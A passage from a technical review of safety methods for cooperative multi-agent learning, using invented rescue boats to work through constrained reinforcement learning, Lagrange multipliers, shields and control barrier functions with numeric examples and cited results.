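where R* is the largest joint penalty possible. Each robot's share of the penalty is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The shares therefore add up to the joint penalty, which isn't true of D. In the two-boat collision D charges 2β for a penalty of β, and in the overcrowded zone it charges nothing at all.

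The formula has its own weakness because R* gives a positive weight even to robots that could not have reduced the penalty. For example, a team of eight boats might incur a fixed penalty P when more than three are in the zone. If four boats are inside, the formula charges each of them P/6 and each of the four outside P/12. If five are inside, no boat could have reduced the penalty alone, so the formula charges all eight P/8, and their shares do not show that entering the zone caused the penalty.

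Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid this extreme case in their experiments because their penalty rises with every extra robot, though by less each time. If the penalty is simplified to the natural logarithm of one plus the number of robots, eleven robots in a corridor cause a penalty of 2.48. Removing one of them reduces it by only 0.09, so the eleven charges under D would add up to about 0.96. Dividing the whole penalty among the robots charges them for all of the blockage, a total of 2.48.

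They tested the method in simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen, and underwater robots that carried chemical samples past coral. Even when only half the robots changed their plans, it reduced side effects more than the alternatives, including a version of difference reward that they had adapted to the problem. They also tested two real wheeled robots on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots were in harmful states 40.3 per cent of the time when they planned only for their own tasks, 38.9 per cent with difference reward, and 10.3 per cent with a version of the new method that also estimated penalties for situations they had not yet met.

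A designer of coevolved boats could borrow the idea of dividing the penalty, but the results do not carry over directly. The robots computed their plans from a model and did not evolve. The method assumes that each robot's movement depends only on its own state and action, so it cannot represent one vehicle blocking or disabling another. It also reduces side effects only as far as the task permits, which is reasonable for an inconvenience in a corridor, but a safety constraint must take priority over the task.

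### Ranking compliant candidates first

A designer can give safety priority without choosing a penalty by changing how the algorithm compares candidates. In the strict version, any feasible candidate, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints, beats any infeasible one. The algorithm ranks feasible candidates by mission score and infeasible ones by how little they break the constraints. Policy B's two extra points could then never make up for a recorded violation, however many missions the algorithm used for the comparison.

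The strict version can get stuck, because the route from one good feasible policy to a better one may pass through infeasible policies. Stochastic ranking relaxes it. When at least one of two neighbours in the ranking is infeasible, the algorithm compares them on mission score alone with a fixed probability, and otherwise on their violations. Infeasible candidates with high scores therefore sometimes survive long enough to produce better offspring.

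*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) shows why the selection step needs some rule of this kind. It studies a hybrid method in which a population of evolving policies supplies experience to a reinforcement learner. When only the learner was made to respect a constraint, through a penalty that adjusted itself during training, evolution still selected for reward alone. Much of the learner's experience then came from policies that ignored the constraint, and the method struggled to combine a high reward with few violations. Hu, Pei and colleagues therefore also used stochastic ranking to select the evolving policies. They tested this on five simulated robots, where the constraint was a limit on the average force at the joints rather than a requirement to avoid collisions.

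In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to assign transport jobs to a fleet of factory vehicles, some of which could break down. The network received its score, based on when the last job finished, only at the end, so its feedback was as sparse as the boats'. The constraint was that the average delay had to stay below 50 time units. The algorithm tried 256 variants of the network in each generation and used stochastic ranking to decide how to update it. It also trained the network more on the problems it was doing badly on.

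The resulting policies met the delay limit 100 per cent of the time on the eight training problems and 97 per cent of the time on eight new problems, which were altered versions of the training ones. A leading method for reinforcement learning with constraints met it 60 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. This is strong evidence that evolution can handle a constraint whose violation becomes known only at the end of a mission. But one network controlled the whole fleet, so the method was not tested with partners that evolve separately. A 3 per cent failure rate may also be acceptable for a limit on average delay in a factory, but it would be far too high for collisions when boats operate among swimmers.

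Stochastic ranking is also closer to a penalty than it appears. To prove that their estimate of the best direction is accurate, Hu and colleagues replace the ranking with a weighted sum:

p × mission score − (1 − p) × penalty for violations

where p is the probability of comparing on score alone. A large enough gain in score can therefore outweigh a violation again, at a rate that depends on p. Only when p is zero does this trade disappear, and the chance of escaping from a poor feasible policy disappears with it.

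Even the strict ranking can act only on violations that occur during testing, so policy B would still count as feasible in 82 per cent of its 20-mission trials. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) therefore adds a separate check. During the search, a policy counts as valid only if it satisfies every constraint in a fixed set of scenarios, and the search concentrates on the scenarios with the worst rewards and violations. A valid policy is then tested in conditions drawn at random from the full range, to establish its safety to a chosen level of confidence and error. These tests could catch a policy like B that happened to pass the fixed scenarios.

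Evolution strategies search by testing random changes to a policy's weights. Diouane, Lucchi and Patil (2022), in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization*, point out that these methods lacked convergence guarantees for problems where the constraints can only be estimated from noisy trials, and they designed an algorithm that has one. It accepts a change only if the estimated improvement is large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover cooperative coevolution, where several populations keep changing the problem for one another.

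### Keeping a range of trade-offs

Multi-objective evolution postpones the choice between rescues and safety until after training. The algorithm scores each candidate separately on each objective. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto front.

In the earlier invented example, boats that cut across traffic led to 18 rescues and 0.4 collisions per mission, and boats that kept clear led to 16 rescues and 0.05 collisions. Neither kind dominates the other, so both stay on the front. The harbour authority can look at the trade-off before deciding, which is easier than guessing in advance how many rescues a collision is worth. But nothing guarantees that any team on the front is safe enough to use.

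Each boat's credit is harder to work out when a team has several scores. *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, by Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, extends difference fitness to this case using hypervolume. With two objectives, hypervolume is the total area covered by the rectangles that stretch from a fixed reference point to the teams on the front. A policy's credit is this area minus the area when a default policy replaces it in its team.

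For the boats, let the horizontal side of each rectangle be the number of rescues and the vertical side be 1 minus the number of collisions per mission. The two teams lie at (18, 0.6) and (16, 0.95), and together cover an area of 16.4. Suppose replacing one boat in the riskier team with a stationary boat would reduce that team's results to 15 rescues and 0.2 collisions. The safer team would then dominate it, and the area would shrink to 15.2. The replaced boat therefore gets a credit of 1.2, even though it may have caused half its team's collisions.

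This is how the method should work if the aim is to map the trade-off, because the riskier team rescues more people than any other. But the algorithm therefore keeps, by design, policies that the harbour may never be willing to use. A designer with a firm limit could discard every team that exceeds it before calculating the front. The study itself had no safety objective. Its two objectives were the rewards for observing two kinds of points with rovers, and a standard multi-objective algorithm found better fronts in less time when it used the new credit measure.

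### Mutations guided by unsafe states

Another approach changes the mutations instead of the selection. *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) uses an agent's past mistakes to make mutations less destructive. While a simulated robot learns by reinforcement learning, the algorithm stores the unsafe states the robot enters, such as being too close to an obstacle. It periodically makes several mutated copies of the robot's network, dividing the random change to each weight by a measure of how strongly that weight affects the robot's actions in the stored states.

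The weights that matter most in dangerous situations change least, so the altered copies of the network try slightly different actions there without losing the rest of their skills. Because the direction of each change is random, selection has to find the copies that are safer. The algorithm keeps a copy only if its reward is no lower than the original's and its safety cost is no higher. Among those, it picks the one that does best on three simple rules, for example that a robot with an obstacle close in front must turn or back away.

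Marchesini and colleagues tested this on navigation tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments with hazards, and repeated each experiment ten times. The robots earned about as much reward as robots trained without regard for safety, with a much lower safety cost. They were roughly as safe as robots trained under an explicit constraint, which often earned little reward because they learned to stand still or drive in circles. The method reduced safety violations but did not eliminate them. When the researchers used ordinary random mutations instead, the robots earned less reward and had a higher safety cost than with plain reinforcement learning.

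Requiring a copy to be no worse on either measure avoids having to decide how much reward to trade for safety, but it also rules out some changes that a harbour operator would want. If the current boat cuts across traffic and makes 18 rescues, the algorithm will reject a boat that keeps clear and makes 16, even though that boat collides only an eighth as often. The method can find safety improvements that don't reduce reward, but it cannot accept any loss of reward in return for a larger safety improvement.

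*MOAE* (2026) applies a similar rule to language-model agents that use tools. It evolves the written policy that guides an agent, but not the underlying model, and treats task success, the quality of the steps taken and safety as separate objectives. A new policy is fit for use only if it at least matches the original on both task success and safety, so an unsafe agent can pass without becoming safer. The rule also depends on a test that can detect differences in safety. In one test set, no attack on the agent succeeded under any of the methods, so they all had the same safety score.

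Using such a rule in cooperative coevolution would take more care than using it with a single robot. A mutated boat may appear safer than its parent only because it ran the mission with more cautious teammates, or less safe only because a teammate rammed it. The algorithm would have to test parent and offspring with the same partners on the same layouts, and test them again as the partners evolved.

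## Learning under an explicit limit on harm

In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty for harm during training until the team meets that limit. A harbour operator, for example, can usually say how many collisions would be tolerable more easily than how many rescues a collision is worth. Researchers developed this approach mostly for single agents trained by reinforcement learning, where the simulator can output reward and harm separately at every step, and later extended it to teams.

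### The constrained cooperative game

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines the cooperative case as one where all agents share a single reward, as the boats do when each receives G. In the most common kind of training, the algorithm can use any information in the simulator, but each trained policy uses only what its own agent can observe.

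A constrained cooperative game adds a second number to every step, the cost. For the boats, the cost could be 1 whenever two of them are within 13 metres of each other and 0 otherwise. The reward stays as it was, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the team's joint policy, J_R is its expected total reward in a mission, J_C is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on J_C. The limit is a constraint and not an objective, because no number of extra rescues makes up for a J_C above d. But it applies to an average, so a team can commit a violation in one mission and still meet the limit. Among teams that meet the limit, cost doesn't affect the ranking. If d is 0.1, a team with a J_C of 0.02 ranks higher than a team with a J_C of 0.1 only if it makes more rescues.

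### How the multiplier finds the penalty

The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines the two numbers into one:

L = J_R − λ × (J_C − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost, and it can't go below zero. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first adjusts the policies to raise L while λ stays fixed. It then measures the average cost and updates the multiplier:

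new λ = λ + η × (J_C − d), or zero if that is negative

where η sets the size of the step. The multiplier keeps rising while the team exceeds the limit, which a fixed penalty cannot do, and falls towards zero while the team meets it.

In the earlier example of the invented boats, teams that cut across traffic average 18 rescues and 0.4 collisions, and teams that keep clear average 16 rescues and 0.05 collisions. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per mission, η is 10, and the team fully adopts whichever conduct scores higher before each update of λ. The scores below omit λ × d, which is the same for both.

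| Round | λ | Score for cutting across | Score for keeping clear | Collisions per mission | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 0.4 | +3 |
| 2 | 3 | 16.8 | 15.85 | 0.4 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 0.05 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 15.8 | 15.73 | 0.4 | +3 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 15.58 | 0.05 | −0.5 |

The multiplier has reached the exchange rate of about 5.7 rescues per collision without anyone calculating it, but it does not settle there. From round 5 it falls by 0.5 a round until it reaches 5.5 again, and the team goes back to cutting across traffic for one round. This cycle repeats every seven rounds and averages exactly 0.1 collisions per mission. The harbour, though, receives only one policy, taken from one point in the cycle, and that policy averages either 0.4 or 0.05 collisions per mission.

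Real learners change their behavior gradually, which softens the swings. But Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that Lagrangian methods tend to oscillate and break their limits in practice, and are very sensitive to their settings. Their method gives an agent a small incentive for staying below the limit, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. The incentive still needs tuning, because in their tests on simulated robots, a weak one brought more reward but frequent violations.

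The multiplier does help with rare violations, which a fixed penalty may fail to prevent. In the earlier example, policy A scores 90 and never commits a violation, while policy B scores 92 but commits one in 1 per cent of its missions. If the limit is one violation per thousand missions and the algorithm measures the violation rate over batches of 20 missions, most batches under B contain no violation and lower λ by 0.001η. A batch with one violation raises it by 0.049η. On average λ rises by 0.009η per update, so evidence of B's violations accumulates over many batches even though most contain none. λ must reach 200 to cancel B's two-point advantage, which takes about 2,200 updates if η is 10.

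### What constrained policy optimisation guarantees

The Lagrangian method does not guarantee that any particular update will respect the limit. Shangding Gu and colleagues tried to provide that guarantee in 2021 with multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO). Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) explain in *SafeDiSTL* that the agents update their policies one after another, each taking account of the teammates that have already changed. An agent looks for the change with the largest estimated gain in reward among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit and alter its policy only slightly. If there is no such change, it takes a step that reduces the cost.

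The restriction to slight changes is what makes a guarantee possible, because an agent that behaves almost as before will meet almost the same situations, and its old estimates remain useful. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, extend one of Gu and colleagues' bounds to a cost that the whole team shares. In outline:

new cost ≤ current cost + estimated effect of the change + K × size of the change

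K = 4γM / (1 − γ)²

The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two policies, taken at its maximum over all states for each agent and then summed over the agents. M is the most that one joint action can raise or lower the expected cost, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. If an update keeps the right-hand side within the limit, the new cost is also within the limit. The formula includes the estimated effect of only one agent's change, so it is safest to read it as covering an update in which that agent's teammates keep their existing policies.

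Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 in their experiments, so K is 360M. If M is one collision, keeping the last term below 0.1 collisions requires a divergence of less than 0.0003. Learning in steps that small would be very slow.

The theory also assumes that the agents are fully cooperative and that they can infer enough about the true state of the world from what they observe. A boat that can't see past a moored ship doesn't meet the second assumption. The practical version of MACPO estimates costs from samples with neural networks, replaces the exact problem with a local approximation, and tries only a limited number of step sizes. Zheng and colleagues point out that its updates therefore don't guarantee that every mission satisfies the constraint. Gu and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds Lagrange multipliers to MAPPO,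 a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for teams, but doesn't inherit the theoretical guarantee.

### Limits for each agent or for the team

A designer can set a separate cost, limit and multiplier for each agent, or one of each for the whole team. Aydeniz and colleagues argue that safety in a cooperative team should be handled at the team level, since a collision between two agents can make the whole mission fail. In their formulation, an individual cost depends on the state and that agent's own action, while a team cost can depend on what all the agents do together.

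Suppose a team of eight boats has a limit of 0.8 collisions per mission. The team could meet that limit even if one reckless boat caused all 0.8. Individual limits of 0.1 would rule that out, but they would also give a boat beside the ferry lane the same limit as a boat in an empty corner. With individual limits, each agent can estimate its future collisions from local information, however large the team is. A team limit calls for an estimate based on everyone's observations and actions, which is usually more accurate but becomes unwieldy as agents are added.

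### Rover teams with a collision limit

Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit on the multi-rover task, this time counting each collision toward the limit. They trained teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers with coupling factors of 3 and 4, ten times per method.

The study mainly addressed exploration. A team that must avoid collisions tries fewer things, so it may never discover that it scores when three rovers are at one point of interest. Many constrained methods encourage exploration by keeping each agent's choice of action partly random, which can itself cause collisions. The study's method, E2C, instead gives an agent a bonus for observations it has rarely had. In the rover task, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the rover has had a similar observation in that mission, weighted by the value of the points of interest.

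E2C teams earned about as much reward as teams trained with MAPPO without a constraint, at about half the collision cost. Team limits worked better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025), a shorter study with simpler simulated agents, found that team limits did better in one of two tasks.

The unconstrained rovers also provide some of the closest evidence on training for mission success alone. They learned from the sparse team score, so any compliance they acquired was incidental, and their collision cost was about twice that of teams that had a limit. These rovers used gradient-based learning, so the figure may differ for coevolved ones.

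The limits were loose, ranging from 20 to 75 per mission depending on the version of the task. A mission lasted at most 80 steps, so a team could satisfy its constraint while incurring a unit of collision cost every four steps under the strictest limit, and nearly every step under the loosest. Such limits suit a study of how reward and cost trade off, but a harbour operator who read only that the teams "satisfied their constraints" would badly overestimate how safe they were.

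Tighter limits led to the opposite failure, poor performance on the task. With six rovers and a limit of 2, the method that relied on random actions couldn't meet the constraint, its multipliers grew without bound, and it earned the least reward. A version without help for exploration had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but did much worse at the task. In two other tasks, where an adversary pushed the agents away from a target or fled from them, agents trained by the existing constrained methods learned early to stand still, which avoided collisions but failed the mission.

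When rewards are sparse, a team that stands still has difficulty learning to move. Standing still meets the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero and the penalty disappears. But the team's first attempts to move cause collisions and earn no reward, so the multiplier rises again before the team finds behaviour whose reward outweighs the penalty.

### Dividing a shared violation

A team limit brings back the problem of credit. When three robots push a package and it hits an obstacle, a shared cost doesn't distinguish the robot that could have steered it away from the two that could not. Zheng and colleagues built SafeDiSTL to divide such costs. The designer writes the constraint as a formula, for example that the package must always stay clear of the obstacles, and the method records the worst breach so far in the mission. A step adds to the cost only if it makes that worst breach worse, by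 an amount Δc. The method then uses the simulator's equations of motion to calculate how strongly each robot's action at that step affects the worst breach in the whole mission. Each of the N robots receives

cost = N × Δc × w

where w is that robot's share of the total influence.

Suppose the package had previously come at most 1 centimetre too close to an obstacle and now comes 4 centimetres too close, so Δc is 3. If the robots' influences are in the ratio 6 to 2 to 2, their costs are 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8, which average 3. If the blame were split equally, each robot's cost would be 3.

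The table shows how often teams in the package task reached the goal, kept the required clearance throughout, or did both. The researchers did six training runs for each method and tested every trained team on 500 missions.

| Training | Goal, 1 obstacle | Clearance | Both | Goal, 3 obstacles | Clearance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
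| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
| SafeDiSTL's cost, equal blame | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |

The first row bears directly on training for mission success alone, because the reward took no account of clearance. Hitting an obstacle did not reduce the reward or end the mission, and the teams broke the constraint in about 90 to 97 per cent of missions. Some of these violations were near misses, since the required clearance included a margin of 2 centimetres. The reward also guided the robots step by step, which a sparse fitness wouldn't do, but the measured violation rates are still very high.

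MACPO, the method with the strongest theory behind it, never delivered the package, and it kept the clearance in fewer than one mission in ten. With equal blame, most teams stayed clear of the obstacle, but almost none got past it. Dividing the blame let many more teams get round one obstacle safely. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL still had the best combined result, but at 3.5 per cent it was of little practical use, and its teams kept the clearance less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

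In a second task, four agents had to stay close enough to communicate while passing through gaps between obstacles. SafeDiSTL's teams reached the goal without losing contact in 43.9 per cent of missions, compared with 32.8 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Teams trained on reward alone did so in 0.8 per cent.

The third task was to route traffic through a city centre without overfilling it, and how blame was divided seems to have mattered little. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as unconstrained training, and a version that divided blame equally completed 79 per cent. Both almost never overfilled the centre. When the researchers changed only the rule for updating the equal-blame version's multiplier, it completed as many trips as unconstrained training and overfilled the centre for just as long. The limit had in effect stopped working, which illustrates the sensitivity that Hazra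 and colleagues warn about.

Two features of SafeDiSTL's cost could cause problems on a river. The cost rises only when a breach is worse than any before it, so a boat that has already passed a teammate at five metres can pass others at six metres for the rest of the mission without adding to it. The method also assigns blame by the strength of a robot's influence and ignores its direction, so a robot pushing the package away from the obstacle may receive the largest share of the blame if its influence is the strongest.

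### Messages triggered by risk

Some violations happen because agents don't know what their teammates are about to do. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) lets agents warn each other. Each agent learns to predict whether it will incur a cost within the next few steps. When the predicted risk is high enough, it posts a short message that its teammates can take into account, containing a summary of its situation, its intended movement and a signal about yielding. The rest of the training is a Lagrangian method.

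Patel and Truong tested this on seven tasks with a cost limit of 25 per mission, training each method three times. In four of the tasks, the agents controlled different joints of a single running robot. Among the versions saved during training that met the limit, Co2PO's best averaged a return of 1,709, against 1,593 for MAPPO-Lagrangian's best. At the end of training, Co2PO's average cost was 12.3 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's was 1.5. Both are within the limit, and the comparison shows how a method can gain reward by incurring more of the cost it is allowed.

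Co2PO also took much longer to meet the limit, needing between 1.6 and 2.8 million of its 3 million training steps, compared with 16,000 steps for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Along the way, its average cost peaked at more than five times the limit. Patel and Truong deliberately accept early violations to let the agents explore, and acknowledge that some real systems could not tolerate such violations. They hurt nobody in a simulator, but would matter to an operator who wanted the boats to keep learning on the water.

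The other three tasks are closer to the harbour, because separate robots had to reach goals in a shared space. In the easiest task, no method incurred any cost, including the two without a constraint, one of which earned the most reward. In the two harder tasks, every method exceeded the limit in every test mission, with average final costs between 47 and 87. In one of these tasks, a method that ignored the constraint had the lowest cost. Training under a limit is therefore no evidence that the finished team meets it, but because the method measures cost separately from reward, a designer can at least see when the team exceeds the limit.

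### What the limit leaves open

A team that has one collision every ten missions averages 0.1 collisions per mission, and so does a team that has a ten-collision pile-up once every hundred missions. A limit on the average therefore allows both teams or neither. The designer can count missions with any violation instead of individual violations, or set a separate, lower limit for serious violations, but these limits still apply to averages.

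In theory, setting the limit to zero would turn a limit on average harm into an absolute rule, because harm is never negative and can average zero only if it never occurs. But the excess over the limit could then never be negative either, so the multiplier would rise with every violation and never come down, which pushes a team towards standing still.

Many versions of the constraint also discount later harm. At a discount factor of 0.9, a collision 50 steps into a mission counts for about half a per cent as much as one at the start. SafeDiSTL drops the discount for its shared constraint for this reason. The designer of a long rescue mission would have to do the same, or boats could learn to take more risks towards the end.

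Someone must also define the cost. A limit on collisions doesn't cover right of way, just as the rescue count didn't, and Co2PO needs a cost at every step and a hand-chosen threshold for what counts as a hazard. The average cost covers only the missions and partners used in training, so a team that meets the limit may still follow a private convention that endangers a ferry.

The safety of the trained policies also depends on their sensors. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that deliberately disturbing what some of the agents observe can make a team trained under safety constraints much less safe while its reward stays about normal. An operator who watched only the number of rescues would not notice the loss of safety.

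### Using a multiplier in coevolution

E2C, SafeDiSTL and Co2PO train policies with gradients, and none evolves separate populations. The evolutionary hybrid that Hu, Pei and colleagues tested included a self-adjusting penalty, but it trained single robots.

The multiplier would be easy to borrow because it requires only a count of violations. In each generation, the algorithm could score teams by G − λ × violations, then raise or lower λ according to the average count. Difference fitness computed from that score would roughly reproduce SafeDiSTL's division of blame without requiring the equations of motion.

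The swings in λ could be worse than in the table. If the algorithm keeps only the top half of each population, cutters disappear soon after λ passes 5.7. λ then falls, perhaps to zero, until a mutation brings cutters back, and they spread because the penalty is too low to stop them. By the time λ has risen again, the boats that kept clear may be gone, and only another mutation can restore them.

The average would also probably overstate violations by the boats the harbour would receive, because half the networks in each generation are new mutants, which are likely to commit more. λ would therefore depend partly on candidates that selection is about to discard. The designer could instead measure violations among the fittest teams, save the last ones that met the limit, and count their violations again on missions that were not used to choose them.

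## Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter acts while the boats are moving, unlike penalties and multipliers, which act only during training. At each step it checks whether the action proposed by a boat's policy would be unsafe, and if so sends a different one to the motors. The check doesn't depend on what the training rewarded, so a filter could in principle keep a team safe even if it had learned from rescues alone. It also applies to every action, whereas a limit on average cost allows some violations. The override on Gonzalez and colleagues' river boats is a simple safety filter.

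### Shields

A shield is a filter that software derives from a formal rule. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) describes shields for teams of learning agents. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, such as "two agents are never in the same square". The designer also supplies a rough model of the environment, which needs only the details that are relevant to the rule. In one example, two agents move along a row of six squares, and the model tracks only the distance between them.

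The software turns the rule and the model into a game between the environment, which can present any situation the model allows, and the shield, which chooses the agents' moves. It finds the states from which the shield can obey the rule forever, and the finished shield blocks any move that leads out of those states. The shield can therefore block a move that doesn't break the rule immediately but could make breaking it unavoidable later. For example, a boat that enters a narrow lock in front of a barge hasn't hit anything yet, but it may no longer be able to avoid a collision.

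If the blue agent chooses to stay in its square and the orange agent next to it tries to move in, the shield makes the orange agent stay where it is and gives it a penalty of 1 so that it learns to stop trying. The shield leaves safe moves unchanged, and when it intervenes, it changes as few agents' moves as possible.

A central shield checks the moves of the whole team together. On the grid maps used by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, each agent has five possible moves, so two agents have 25 combinations and eight would have 390,625. They could not build a central shield for more than two agents on these maps. Their factored shields divide the map instead, and each shield monitors the agents in one three-by-three block of squares. To cross into another block, an agent must leave one shield and join the next. If the next shield rejects the move, the agent stays where it is.

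On four maps, pairs of agents trained with a 30-point penalty for each collision still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions in testing. With either a central shield or factored shields, they had none. The shields sometimes slowed the agents. On one map, they needed 11.0 steps to reach their targets without a shield, 12.1 with a central shield and 13.2 with factored ones. On another, they arrived sooner with a shield, in 28.4 or 30.0 steps instead of 42.9. In two tasks with four agents, factored shields prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, agents trained using MADDPG and a small collision penalty collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other.

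With a simpler learning algorithm, raising the penalty instead of adding a shield did not reliably prevent collisions, and on two of the maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets.

The shields could always fall back on a command to stay in place. A boat with its motor off drifts in a current, so a shield for boats would need to model the current, and its guarantee would depend on how accurate that model was.

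*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning as another way to avoid a central shield. Each agent's shield is correct as long as the other agents behave in a stated way, which their own shields enforce. The paper's training method suits teams without circular dependencies, such as a convoy in which each vehicle has to watch only the one ahead, rather than boats that meet in open water and depend on each other.

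### Control barrier functions

A shield of this kind works with a limited set of situations and moves, but a boat's speed and heading vary continuously. For such systems engineers often use control barrier functions, whose theory *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out. The designer chooses a function h of the system's state x that is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe set contains every state where

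h(x) ≥ 0

The designer also needs a model of motion in the form

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the control input, f describes how the state changes without it, and g describes what the input adds. The filter permits only inputs that satisfy

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no control input, for instance because a current is carrying the boat. L_g h multiplied by u is the part of the change that comes from the boat's own control. Their sum is the rate at which the safety margin h grows or shrinks. The function α sets how fast the margin may shrink. It increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the margin may shrink quickly far from the edge of the safe set but not at all at the edge. A system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore cannot leave it. The filter picks the permitted input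 closest to the one the policy proposed.

Suppose a boat is heading straight for a moored barge and must stay 13 metres away. Let d be the gap in metres, so that h = d − 13, and let the control input be the boat's speed v. The gap shrinks at the rate v, so L_f h is 0 and L_g h is −1. If α(h) is 0.2h, the condition becomes

v ≤ 0.2 × (d − 13)

A boat whose policy commands 1.7 metres per second can keep that speed until the gap to the barge is 21.5 metres. It then has to slow down, and it keeps getting closer to the 13-metre limit but never crosses it. If the barge is moving towards the boat at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks even when the boat is stopped, so L_f h is −1 and the speed limit is 1 metre per second lower.

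| Gap | Highest speed, barge moored | Highest speed, barge approaching |
|---|---|---|
| 23 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 18 m | 1.0 m/s | 0 |
| 15 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.6 m/s (reverse) |
| 13 m | 0 | −1.0 m/s (reverse) |

The example lets the boat change speed instantly. If it could slow down by only 0.1 metres per second each second, it would need about 14.5 metres to stop from 1.7 metres per second. If it began braking 21.5 metres from the barge, it would stop about 7 metres away. *Control Barrier Functions* covers both complications in this case, the limits on what the motors can do and inputs that affect the margin only indirectly, through the speed. One remedy is to include the braking distance in h, which works if the designer knows how well the boat brakes.

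### Assumptions about other vessels and about motion

When two boats approach each other, the gap shrinks at the sum of their speeds, so the safe speed for one depends on the speed of the other. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) points out that the plain filter is therefore not distributed, because the constraint on one agent's action contains the other agents' actions. The designer has to assume something about how the other boat will act. If both boats use the same filter, each can take half of the allowance, v ≤ 0.1 × (d − 13), and the sum stays within the limit. A ferry that doesn't use the filter could exceed its half and push the sum over the limit.

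Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, add the braking distance to the required separation, and for two agents they assume that both will brake. Two boats that meet head-on at 1.7 metres per second, and can each brake at the rate above, need a combined 28.9 metres to stop, so the filter begins to brake when they are 41.9 metres apart. If only one boat brakes, it needs a gap of more than 43 metres to stop before they meet, so they collide unless one of them turns.

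A filter that assumes the worst case can restrict the boats too much. If a ferry can travel at 4 metres per second and the filter must allow for it coming straight at a boat, the boat has to back away whenever the gap is less than 33 metres, even if the ferry is about to turn aside. The water in Gonzalez and colleagues' rescue task is only 60 metres across, so two ferries could leave the boats almost nowhere to work.

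A filter can also have no safe action available. In the table, a boat 15 metres from the approaching barge has to reverse at 0.6 metres per second. If it can reverse at only 0.5, no input satisfies the condition. This is more likely with several vessels nearby, since moving away from one may mean moving towards another. In Guo and colleagues' method, a vehicle that moves in a plane can exactly satisfy at most two active limits, because it has only two directions of control. If three vessels are at the boat's limit, the method produces a compromise between the three limits.

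Designers therefore plan for cases where the filter finds no safe action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter takes a fixed number of search steps to look for an action close to the proposed one that a learned safety measure certifies. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses soft constraints, so its filter can return an action that slightly breaks a limit when it finds nothing better. Both designs ensure that the motors receive an action, but neither guarantees that it is safe.

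The model of motion can also be wrong. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filter simulates a drone's next moves and allows for a set amount of error in the simulation. The largest error they measured on a real drone was 0.127, but they set the allowance at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations, because there were many outliers and a larger allowance would have made the filter more restrictive. The proof behind the filter therefore does not cover some of the errors they had measured.

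### Learned barrier functions

Writing the barrier function h by hand is difficult when many vehicles with momentum share a crowded space, so researchers have trained neural networks to represent it. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) prove in *GCBF+* that one suitable barrier function can keep a team of any size safe, with each agent using only local information. They train a candidate function and a control policy together, using a graph neural network so that both can handle any number of neighbours. The system can use raw laser-scanner readings. They tested it on a swarm of drones that swapped positions and docked on a moving target.

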